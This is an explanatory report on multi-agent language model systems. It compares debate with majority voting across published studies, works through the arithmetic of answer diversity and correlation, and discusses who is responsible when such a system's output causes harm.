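# Diversity and accountability in multi-agent language model systems that propose, debate and select outputs

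## How systems of several language models propose, discuss and choose answers

A multi-agent language model system uses several language models, or several copies of one, to produce a single result for a task. A language model writes by choosing one fragment of text (a token) after another, partly at random, so two copies of the same model can answer the same question differently. Researchers have tried such systems on mathematics, programming, medical diagnosis and fact-checking. The arguments for and against them resemble those for and against committees. Several attempts can explore more possibilities than one, and a second reader may catch a mistake. But members who listen to each other may end up with the same idea, discussion takes time, and it can be hard to tell who was responsible for a bad decision.

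An agent is one running instance of a language model with its own instructions, its own context (the text it has to work from) and possibly tools, such as web search. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLMs are large language models). The model reads its context, picks an action, reads the result and picks the next action. An agent that answers an exam question may have no tools and go through the loop only once.

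Agents differ mostly in their context. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes instances that "run with separate conversation contexts" while ordinary program code coordinates them. Two agents can use the same model and still have different information, for example because only one has read a certain document.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a town council asks a system of three agents how to stop a street from flooding. Each agent answers without seeing the others' work. One suggests wider drains, another higher kerbs, and the third a pond in the park uphill to hold storm water. These answers are proposals, meaning candidate outputs produced before any selection.

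The agents then discuss their proposals. Each receives the other two answers and a request to reconsider. *UMAS* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty in multi-agent systems, reproduces a plain version of such a prompt. The other agents' responses come first, then the line "Use these opinions carefully as additional advice", then a request for an updated answer. A second prompt in the same paper, for a system named DyLAN, adds a warning that the other answers might all be wrong and an instruction to score each from 1 to 5. An agent's response to such a prompt depends on what the others wrote. This dependence is called conditioning, and a debate is one or more rounds of it. In the council's case, suppose the agent that proposed kerbs argues that they are cheap and quick to build, and the other two agree.

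The last step is selection, which reduces the three answers to one. Kerbs win the vote three to nil, and the council receives a page recommending them. The council cannot learn that two of the three agents started with a different answer, or that a pond was considered, unless somebody kept the trace, the full record of what each agent read, wrote and did.

*ARLArena* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes a full procedure for proposing, debating and choosing answers. An odd number of agents answer independently. If more than half agree, the system accepts their answer without debate. Otherwise each agent receives the task, the distinct answers from the previous round and the reasoning behind them, and either backs one of those answers or offers a new one. The rounds continue until a majority forms. If none has formed by a fixed limit, the system picks one of the remaining answers at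 random.

### Who reads whom

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can read or message which others. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) describes it as a directed graph, with a point for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent can see another's output.

In the sparsest arrangement, the agents don't communicate with each other, and their answers go straight to a vote or to a program that combines them. The agents can all run at the same time. Working separately keeps them from spreading mistakes to each other, but also from correcting them.

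In all-to-all debate, every agent reads every other agent's answers. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, found this topology in 72.2% of the 151 debate designs they surveyed, and they attribute its popularity more to convention than to systematic comparison. Their survey includes only systems whose agents discuss a shared task, so the figure leaves out independent voting and most divisions of labour. In 42.4% of the designs, agents speak in turn, so early answers can anchor later ones. This bias shrinks when all the agents write at once and then exchange answers, though the results still have to be reconciled.

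A third option is an orchestrator, an agent or program that divides the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent plans the investigation and creates other agents to search in parallel. The search agents do not need to see each other's results. The orchestrator sees them all, so it can catch contradictions, but if it misreads them, it can spoil all the work that follows.

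In a chain of roles, each agent's output is the next agent's input, as when a programmer agent passes code to a reviewer, which passes it to a tester. A chain needs few messages, but an early error can persist to the end. Many systems mix these forms. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hybrid design that has an orchestrator but also lets workers exchange a limited number of messages.

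### Selectors

The selector is whatever picks the final output. Motger and colleagues could identify a definite selection rule in 97 designs. Of these, 46.4% used a majority vote and 20.6% required consensus. The rest used a judge's evaluation of the arguments, numerical scores, votes weighted by factors such as stated confidence, or a plain average.

A program can count votes only if it can tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for longer answers such as a flood plan. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses another model for this, a "strict consensus judge" instructed to treat abbreviations and spelling variants as agreement and a different date or name as disagreement. If the judge finds no consensus, a moderator model reviews every round and chooses the most likely answer, with a confidence score from 0 to 100.

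A judge model can also choose the answer from the outset. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), the judge is told to pick the better of two candidates, or the closer one if both are wrong, so it cannot reject both. Tillmann notes that a judge gives a debate a clear ending but concentrates power in one model, which may, for instance, favour an answer because of its position in the list. Models that must reach consensus instead may never do so, which is why almost every system caps the number of rounds. Other designs use a tournament of paired comparisons or leave the choice to a person.

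Tillmann cites Arrow's impossibility theorem to argue that no selector can be best. The theorem shows that no rule for combining individual rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. This argument seems to stretch the theorem, because those conditions concern fair treatment of voters' preferences, and a system designed to find a correct answer doesn't need to treat its agents fairly. The analogy is closer for questions with no correct answer, like the council's.

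### How reading changes a set of proposals

A selector can only pick from what the agents propose, so the variety of their proposals matters. Simple arithmetic shows how conditioning can affect that variety.

Suppose an agent working alone proposes drains with probability 0.6, kerbs with probability 0.3 and the pond with probability 0.1. At least one of three independent agents will propose an idea that has probability p with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, which is 0.936 for drains, 0.657 for kerbs and 0.271 for the pond. The sum, 1.86, is the average number of distinct ideas the three agents produce.

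Now let the second and third agents read the first one's answer, and let each of them copy it half the time and otherwise answer independently. There are three cases:

- Both copy (probability 0.25), which leaves one idea.
- Exactly one copies (probability 0.5), which leaves two independent draws and an average of 1.54 ideas.
- Neither copies (probability 0.25), which gives 1.86 as before.

The weighted average is 1.49. The chance that any agent proposes the pond falls from 27% to 19%, while the chance that all three agents agree rises from 24% to 54%. A consensus rule would therefore find agreement more than twice as often, even though no agent's answers have improved. Inspecting the agents one at a time would not reveal that the set has become less diverse, because each agent still proposes the pond 10% of the time.

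*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) draws the same distinction between debate, in which "each round conditions on prior outputs", and parallel samples that a program combines afterwards. Reading earlier outputs doesn't always lead to copying. If the three agents were told to avoid any idea already proposed, and obeyed, they would produce all three ideas every time. An agent might also combine two proposals into a fourth that no agent would have reached alone. Convergence is welcome when the popular idea is right, so the effects of debate on accuracy and on diversity need separate experiments. Those on diversity require some way to tell a different idea from the same idea in different words.

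Agents that work independently can still be limited by sharing a model. In 81.5% of the designs in Motger and colleagues' survey, the agents in a debate shared one underlying model. Such a team is homogeneous, at least in its model, and its members have the same odds of suggesting any particular idea when given the same prompt. If the model would never suggest a pond in response to that prompt, a hundred independent copies won't either. A heterogeneous team, whose agents differ in model, instructions or tools, might suggest one.

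### What another agent adds, and what it costs

The same arithmetic gives the benefit of each extra agent, at least when the benefit is new ideas. The table extends it to four agents. In the third column, every agent after the first copies half the time. The last column gives the number of answers that agents must read in each round of an all-to-all debate.

| Agents | Distinct ideas, independent | Distinct ideas, with copying | Answers to read per round |
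|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.27 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.86 | 1.49 | 6 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1.66 | 12 |

Adding a fourth independent agent raises the number of ideas by about 0.2. In a debate, a fourth agent adds somewhat less and doubles the amount of text to be read. Tillmann cites a derivation of the same pattern for a judge who receives the full history of an all-to-all debate, where the amount of text the judge must read grows with the square of the number of agents.

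Teams and debates also need more model calls than a single agent. By Kim and colleagues' count, one agent that works through k steps makes roughly k calls. A team of n independent agents makes about n × k calls, plus one to combine the results, and a debate of d rounds makes about d × n × k, plus one. With ten steps, three agents and two rounds, the single agent makes roughly 10 calls, the independent team 31 and the debate 61.

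A single agent keeps everything it has learned in one running memory. Agents in a team have to compress their information into messages, which loses some of it. Kim and colleagues call this the "coordination tax". The full coordination cost includes tokens, time and this lost information.

A team of agents may outperform a single agent because it uses more compute, not because the agents work together. A team that makes 61 calls should do better than an agent that makes 10, so a fairer comparison is with a single agent that can use as much compute as the whole team. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) advises developers to start with the simplest pattern that could work.

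### Three senses of responsibility

Suppose the council raises the kerbs, and the next storm sends the water into basements one street over. Who is responsible? Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, build on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to show that the question has several meanings. Three of them matter most here: what caused the output, whose job it was, and who answers for it in law. (They treat moral responsibility as a fourth.)

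The causal question is the broadest. Under the everyday test, something is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. This test fails for a unanimous vote, because kerbs would still win if any one of the three votes were removed, so no single vote seems to have caused the result. Porter and colleagues prefer a test under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the result. Any two votes are enough for a majority of three, and each is necessary within its pair, so all three votes count as causes. This test handles the unanimous vote better, but it treats the votes as equal, although the trace would show that two of them followed from one agent's argument about cost. Finding which agent or component produced an output or an error is called attribution, and ranking the contributions requires a finer measure than this test.

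Role-responsibility concerns the tasks and duties that come with a position. On Porter and colleagues' account, an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, and a multi-agent system can leave an important task unassigned. In the example, each agent was assigned to answer the council's question and the voting rule to count the votes, but nobody was assigned to check where the water would go next. The output can therefore fail even when every part performs its role. The judge model described earlier is an even clearer case, because it does exactly what its instructions require when it returns the less wrong of two wrong answers.

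Liability, the third sense, is exposure to legal sanction. It can fall only on people and institutions, since no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. In the common law of negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. For the flooded basements, the possible defendants include the company that trained the model, the firm that wrote the agents' instructions and the voting rule, and the council. None of them wrote the recommendation, so accountability in the full sense, an identifiable party's duty to explain an output and answer for its consequences, has to be established from what each of them did.

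Long before language models, philosophers discussed the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute to an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and the investigators found it hard to blame any one person.

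Porter and colleagues describe a different danger, that the person closest to the event is blamed too easily. Such a person is sometimes called a "liability sink". After an Uber car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable. The driver had been negligent, but investigators had also documented engineering failures at the company. In the flood example, the most likely liability sink is the council engineer, who approved the kerbs on the basis of one page and had no trace to consult.

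## Debate compared with voting on questions that have a right answer

When a question has a known answer, researchers can check whether agents that come to agree also become more accurate. The natural baseline for a debate is a plain vote on the answers the agents gave before reading each other's.

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) described the form of all-to-all debate that many later studies follow, in which copies of one model exchange answers and reasoning for a fixed number of rounds. In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent counts 225 gems and the other 595, which is correct. After reading the other agent's working, the first agent changes its answer to 560, and a round later to 595.

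Du and colleagues found that debate did better than voting with three ChatGPT agents and two rounds. On sums with six two-digit numbers, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote 69.0% and a debate 81.8%. On grade-school word problems the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, with margins of error nearly as large as debate's lead over the vote. The debates also used at least twice as many model calls as the votes. Still, some debates reached the right answer after every agent started out wrong, which a vote on first answers cannot do. Du and colleagues also found the agents rather "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

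### Five agents on seven benchmarks

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tried to separate the benefit of asking several agents from the benefit of letting them talk to each other. They used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, five copies of Llama-3.1-8B. Both are small models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters. In one debate design, each agent read every other agent's answers. In another, each agent read only some of the others' answers, and in a third, a central agent combined the answers. They ran each design for two, three and five rounds, making nine variants. The table gives the share of correct answers for Qwen.

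| Benchmark | Questions | One agent | Best debate variant | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 300 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Formal logic | 126 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 300 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| CommonsenseQA | 300 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
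| HH-RLHF (choosing the better reply) | 300 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

A single agent averaged 0.72 over the seven benchmarks, the best debate variant 0.74 and the vote 0.77. For Llama, the averages were 0.62, 0.70 and 0.72. Debates with a central agent did worst, averaging below a single agent with both models.

With Qwen, the vote's lead in the average comes entirely from arithmetic and GSM8K. On the other five benchmarks, the all-to-all debate with two rounds averaged 0.70 against 0.69 for the vote. At least one debate variant beat the vote on five of the seven benchmarks, but these wins were small (at most eight questions out of 300), and picking the best of nine variants biases the comparison toward debate. With Llama, the vote won on five benchmarks, and debate won on formal logic and HH-RLHF.

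The format of the questions probably explains part of the split. Agents that get a sum wrong tend to give different wrong answers, so two matching right answers can outvote three wrong ones. If five agents were each right 81% of the time and erred independently, at least three would be right on about 95% of questions, but the vote was right on 99%. On a question with four options, wrong answers match more often, so the vote loses this advantage.

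Choi and colleagues also found that the method of extracting answers from the agents' text can change whether debate or voting scores higher. On GSM8K, debate scored 0.75 and voting 0.67 under the extraction rules of Du and colleagues, but debate scored 0.89 and voting 0.94 when the agents were told to put the final answer in a fixed format. The older rules had marked many correct answers as wrong, and debate seems to have helped partly by tidying up the format of the answers.

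Their checks on larger models were brief. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debate scored within half a percentage point of each other on two benchmarks. With three GPT-4 agents, debate won narrowly on CommonsenseQA, tied on HellaSwag and lost narrowly on two others. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, gives more reason to think that model size matters. In that study, voting clearly beat consensus debate for models with about 8 billion parameters, but consensus debate generally won for models with 30 billion or more.

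### A model of agents that count answers

To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a list of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one answers correctly with probability 3/5. When it reads other agents' answers, it adds one to the matching count for each answer, regardless of the arguments given.

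Let a be an agent's count for the right answer and S the sum of all its counts, so that its belief in the right answer is p = a/S. Suppose it reads n answers, including its own last one. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. If c of the n answers are right, the new belief is (a + c)/(S + n).
2. Each agent answers correctly with a probability equal to its own belief, so the expected value of c is the sum of the n beliefs.
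3. If those beliefs average p, their sum is np. The expected new belief is therefore (a + np)/(S + n).
4. Since a = pS, this equals p(S + n)/(S + n), which is p.

On average, a round of debate does not change the agent's belief in the right answer. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, since any single bet can win or lose but the expected change is zero.

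The third step requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This always holds when identical agents all read one another, because they start with the same counts and add the same answers. It can fail in other topologies. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, each starting with one count for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. If only the agent at one end answers correctly, their beliefs in the right answer after a round are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25. The middle agent reads all three, and their average is 0.38, so its belief should drift down from 0.40 in the next round.

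### The same average belief, but a worse vote

The theorem concerns an individual agent's belief. The group's vote can still become less accurate, as a small example shows.

In an example with five agents that all read one another's answers, each agent starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so it is right with probability 0.6. A majority vote on their first answers is right with probability 0.683. After one round of debate, every agent has added the same five answers to its counts, so all five hold the same new belief. The table lists the possible cases.

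| Right answers among the first five | Probability | New belief of every agent | Chance that a new vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.163 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.4 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.230 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.346 | 0.6 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.7 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.8 | 0.942 |

The probability-weighted average of the new beliefs is exactly 0.60, as the theorem requires. The chance that a new vote is right averages only 0.667, and it falls to 0.662 after a second round.

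The loss arises because an unlucky first round shifts all five agents in the same direction, and a vote can cancel out independent errors but not a shared shift. Lucky rounds do not make up for this, because moving every belief from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 0.154 to the vote's accuracy, while moving it to 0.5 subtracts 0.183. The chance that all five agents agree also rises from 8.8% to 12.3%, so the group looks more certain even though its vote is less reliable.

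When the agents start out more likely to be wrong than right, shared luck raises the vote's accuracy, from 0.317 to 0.333 with counts of 2 and 3. A vote amplifies whichever answer is most popular, so it selects well only when the right answer is the most likely one.

Choi and colleagues test the theorem against the agents' average accuracy, which they call essentially flat across rounds, but the results fit the theorem less closely than that suggests. After the first exchange, the Qwen agents' average fell from 0.81 to 0.54 on arithmetic and from 0.87 to 0.77 on GSM8K. The averages then changed little on most benchmarks, though on formal logic they fell from 0.49 to 0.40 over the next four rounds. Agents that only counted answers would show no such drops on average, so debate itself lowered accuracy on these tasks.

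If a neutral process gains nothing, a debate needs some bias towards the right answer to improve accuracy. Choi and colleagues measured the possible gain by preventing any agent that produced the right answer from changing it. Qwen's average rose as high as 0.84. No real system can do this, because it would need the right answer in advance. In two practical substitutes, agents either kept any answer that matched the previous majority or copied the majority 30% of the time. Both improved debate, but only to about 0.76, just short of the plain vote.

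### When one good argument outweighs a majority

Hu and colleagues (2025) start from different assumptions and prove that debate can beat a vote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, restate their result beside the martingale theorem. In Hu and colleagues' model, each response is evidence about a hidden "concept", roughly the correct way to understand the problem. An agent judges each candidate concept by how well it explains the question and everything that the agents have written. The proof has two main conditions, along with some technical ones:

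- Given the concept, an agent's next response does not depend on the question or on the earlier discussion.
- At the start, at least one agent gives a response that fits the true concept better than any other concept.

Under these conditions, the outcome of the debate is more likely to be right than a vote on the first answers.

Suppose two candidate concepts are equally plausible at first. One agent writes a clear derivation that is nine times as likely under the true concept as under the false one. Two others write vague arguments, each twice as likely under the false concept as under the true one. The odds are then 9 to 4 in favour of the true concept, so an agent that weighs the arguments this way sides with the minority, while a vote picks the false concept two to one. With four vague arguments the odds become 9 to 16, and the debate also favours the false concept.

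The two theories differ on whether agents are more likely to be persuaded by a right answer than by a wrong one. Choi and colleagues count a derivation as one more answer, while Hu and colleagues take its quality into account. Hu and colleagues' calculation also treats each vague argument as separate evidence, which overstates how much evidence these arguments provide when copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

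### Which way agents switch

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested debate in groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with ten line-ups on three benchmarks. The vote after debate was less accurate than the vote before it in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. The largest loss was 12 points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, for a group of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents. A group with one agent of each model gained 5.6 points on the same benchmark. Many of the other differences were small compared with their standard errors, which were mostly one to four points.

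More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. An agent was most likely to drop a right answer when no other agent had given it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not significantly reduce the harmful switches.

Counts of how often agents switch between right and wrong answers can mislead. If 90 of 100 first answers are right, only ten can improve and 90 can get worse, so switches from right to wrong may outnumber switches from wrong to right even when agents judge arguments fairly well. Some agents would also have changed their answers without reading the other agents' responses.

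Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, addressed both problems. They ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds on difficult versions of GSM8K and MMLU, and compared debate with isolated self-correction, in which each agent gets a similar request to revise but sees only its own previous answer. They also measured the share of right answers that agents abandoned and the share of wrong answers that they corrected. All figures in the table are percentages.

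| Model and benchmark | Vote after debate | Vote after self-correction | Right answers abandoned in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 58.8 | 61.0 | 6.9 | 18.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 20.7 | 48.3 | 70.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 39.3 | 41.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 60.7 | 66.7 | 12.9 | 18.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 62.0 | 65.3 | 14.8 | 17.7 |
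| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Hard | 45.0 | 47.7 | 21.4 | 15.8 |

Debate scored lower than voting in every row, although chance could explain both Llama results. In a further control, agents read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen teams in this control scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard, higher than when they read reasoning about the problem they were solving.

Truncated answers may partly explain Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard, where agents had only 350 tokens per answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that the same limit cut off most of Ministral's answers on MMLU-Hard, because reading other agents' answers made its own longer. They raised the limit for MMLU-Hard but not for GSM-Hard. Choi and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens, so truncation may also account for some of their agents' trouble with arithmetic.

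The effect of agents reading each other's answers is clearest in the Qwen teams. On GSM-Hard, an average of 83.5% of the agents gave the same answer after debate, against 73.0% after self-correction. At the start, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on 39.7% of problems. This share rose to 70.3% after three rounds of self-correction but only to 64.5% after three rounds of debate, so even a perfect selector would have found a right answer on fewer problems after debate.

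These results and Choi and colleagues' main ones come from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and two of the three models Wynn and colleagues used are about that size. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) mainly used GPT-4o, a much more capable model. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and disagreed on 1,048 of them. On nearly all of these, each agent then answered again under three separate conditions: reconsidering alone, seeing the other agents' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

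Agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. In the other 3,277 cases, the agent kept its answer. In 960 of these (29.3%), it then switched to another agent's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. Of these switches, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

Hao and colleagues then compared agents whose first answers had equal support from the group. When agents saw only the others' choices, those that were wrong switched to an available right answer 33.1% of the time, and those that were right switched to a wrong one 24.4% of the time. Agents therefore somewhat favoured right answers, which the counting model doesn't account for. When agents also saw the others' reasoning, the rates rose to 40.4% and 32.1%. The reasoning made agents switch more often in both directions but didn't make them better at telling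 right answers from wrong ones.

The number of other agents with the right answer mattered far more. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues constructed the answers of four other agents. The agent under test ended up right 14% of the time when one of the four was right, 61% when two were, and 89% when three were. When only one agent is right, the good argument that Hu and colleagues describe therefore seldom persuades the others.

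Debate did not make the group's vote more accurate than having agents reconsider alone, and it used 57% more tokens. On the disputed questions, individual accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone and to 45.9% with full debate. But an additional right answer helps a vote only when it tips the majority, and over all 4,900 questions the vote was right 77.35% of the time with either method. Debate corrected 107 group answers that were wrong when agents reconsidered alone, but got another 107 wrong that had been right.

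Smaller checks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus also found at least as many helpful switches as harmful ones, but with wide margins of error. When reconsidering alone on MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. All three models were vulnerable to a plausible wrong argument. In 500 cases that Hao and colleagues picked because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64% of the time when shown only the answer and 87% when also shown a tailored justification. On the same cases, adding the justification raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus.

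*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports a similar result for panels of judge models. Before debate, the judges were unanimous on only 25% of the candidates. Most of the later convergence came from taking a second look and seeing the other judges' verdicts, and full debate added only 4.3 percentage points. Unanimity also makes outside checks harder to use, because replacing one judge's vote with the result of an actual test can change the outcome only when the panel is within one vote of flipping.

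### Debating only when an agent is unsure

If debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could use it only where it is likely to help. For example, it could start a debate only when the first answers contain no majority. Yoa and colleagues instead use the confidence of a single agent, the leader, which answers first. If the model gave a low probability to any token in that answer, or spread its probabilities over many alternatives, a second agent challenges the answer. A supporting agent and then an expert can follow, and the process stops as soon as the leader is confident.

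With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems, this method scored 87.2%, a vote among seven answers 86.4%, and an ordinary three-agent debate 74.8%. The method beat the vote by only four problems, and shuffling the order of the helpers moved its score between 86.6% and 87.2%, so the two are about equally accurate. Its clearer advantage is that it used roughly 1,100 tokens per problem, against 5,200 for the vote. Ordinary debate did better than the seven-way vote with GPT-4.1-mini on 1,324 of the hardest problems, scoring 86.4% against 84.7%.

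Low confidence is a useful but imperfect trigger for debate. In a combined sample from both models, answers whose least certain token had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, while those below 0.50 were right 50.9%. A system that skipped debate above a high confidence threshold would therefore accept the 14.5% of the most confident answers that were wrong.

Yoa and colleagues also prove that selective debate improves on the leader alone, but they assume that the leader does no worse on average when its helpers have nothing correct to offer. GPT-4o's response to well-argued wrong answers makes that assumption doubtful. Their experiments also don't test an unsure leader that thinks again by itself. Such rethinking alone produced all of the improvement in the vote for Hao and colleagues' agents.

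## Sixteen copies of one model compared with two different models

Most of these experiments used copies of one model as agents, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. A team of different models might therefore need fewer agents. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* and found that two agents with different models and instructions could match sixteen identical ones.

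Their teams had 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 agents and drew on three small models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Four of the seven benchmarks (GSM8K, formal logic, professional medicine and HellaSwag) also appear in Choi and colleagues' study. The others were ARC (school science questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Each debate lasted four rounds.

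Yang and colleagues gave the agents different models, different personas (such as "You are an expert mathematician"), both or neither. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, across the seven benchmarks. For teams whose agents all use the same model, the figure is also an average over the three models.

| What differs between agents | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones, vote | Best accuracy at any size, vote | Agents needed, debate | Best accuracy, debate |
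|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 65.5 | 16 | 65.5 |
| Persona | 8 | 66.0 | 12 | 66.1 |
| Model | 4 | 71.5 | 4 | 71.3 |
| Model and persona | 2 | 76.9 | 2 | 77.4 |

Sixteen identical agents scored 65.3% by vote and 65.5% after debate. Two agents that differed in both ways scored 67.7% and 67.9%. Two agents therefore need both kinds of difference to match sixteen identical ones, and it takes four agents if only the model differs. The vote figures are less certain than the debate figures, because another table in the paper implies 72.5% for the same two-agent vote.

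If a coin toss settles disagreements between two agents, the pair is right whenever both members are right and half the time when only one is. Its accuracy is therefore the average of its members' accuracies, however different their mistakes, so voting can't help by cancelling errors. The pair's lead in voting must come from more accurate members. The personas may have improved individual answers, and a pair can include only two of the three models averaged in the baseline.

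The paper breaks down the formal logic results by model, which allows a stricter comparison. Sixteen Llama agents with different personas scored 54.8% by vote, well ahead of the mixed pair's 48.4%. When teams of equal size voted, the mixed team beat the best single-model team with personas at three of five sizes, by at most five questions out of 126. Its leads after debate were much larger, up to 14 percentage points, mainly because debate lowered the single-model teams' scores. With eight agents, the mixed team scored 53.2% after debate, while eight Llama agents with personas scored 52.4% by voting alone.

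Yang and colleagues also tried personas on two OpenAI models. Personas raised the score of two gpt-4.1-mini agents from 46.8% to 55.6% when the agents voted on answers. The gain for gpt-5-mini was far larger, but its identical agents scored 0% in pairs and 6% in teams of sixteen on four-option questions, where random guessing would score 25%. These low scores seem more likely to come from a fault in reading the agents' answers than from a lack of diversity.

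### Redundancy without communication

Agents that never communicate can still give the same answers, because they share a model's knowledge and habits. For example, a model might always answer a quarter of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, always answer another quarter wrongly because of a misconception, and answer the remaining half correctly half the time. Even though copies of this model answer each question independently, if one copy gets a question wrong, the next probably will too. Across the whole set, the correlation between two copies' correctness is 0.5. Comparing sixteen copies' answers shows which answers the model tends to give, but not which of them come from misconceptions.

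A standard formula from survey sampling puts a number on this redundancy. Suppose N estimates each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is (σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r). The average of M independent estimates has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of estimates:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Correlation r | 2 agents | 4 agents | 16 agents | Limit (1/r) |
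|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.08 | 6.40 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

With r = 0.5, sixteen agents count as 16/8.5, or about 1.9, and no number of agents can count as more than 2.

The formula applies to averages and is only illustrative for votes. In the example, a vote's accuracy stays at 50% however many copies take part. If the questions were open-ended and the wrong answers on the uncertain half were all different, a large vote would pick the right answer on that half. Its overall accuracy would then approach 75%, even though the formula gives 1.9 for sixteen copies in both cases.

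Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applied the same formula to agreement between answers. Without communicating, copies of Qwen2.5-7B agreed so often on difficult multiple-choice questions that their effective number could not exceed about 1.1. On arithmetic problems with free-form answers, the effective number kept growing slowly as copies were added, because wrong answers varied more. This measure also treats agreement on a right answer as redundancy, so a low number doesn't always mean the team shares mistakes.

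By the same formula, if sixteen copies have a correlation of 0.5, two different agents must be almost independent to match them, with a correlation of about 0.06. If the copies have a correlation of 0.75, they count as only 1.31 independent agents, while two different agents with a correlation of 0.45 count as 1.38. The second case may be closer to reality. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reports correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between models of one family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families, and copies of one model are presumably at least as correlated as models of one family. Two different agents can therefore plausibly match sixteen copies, mostly because such highly correlated copies add little beyond the first.

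### Counting effective channels

Yang and colleagues use the term "effective channel" for an independent source of information about the answer. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way provide one channel, and two that take different routes provide two. They estimate the number of channels with a quantity called K*, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. The calculation has four steps:

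1. An embedding model converts each agent's full reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction for texts with similar content. Each vector is scaled to length 1.
2. The cosine similarity of every pair of vectors goes into a table, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Dividing the table by the number of agents makes its diagonal sum to 1.
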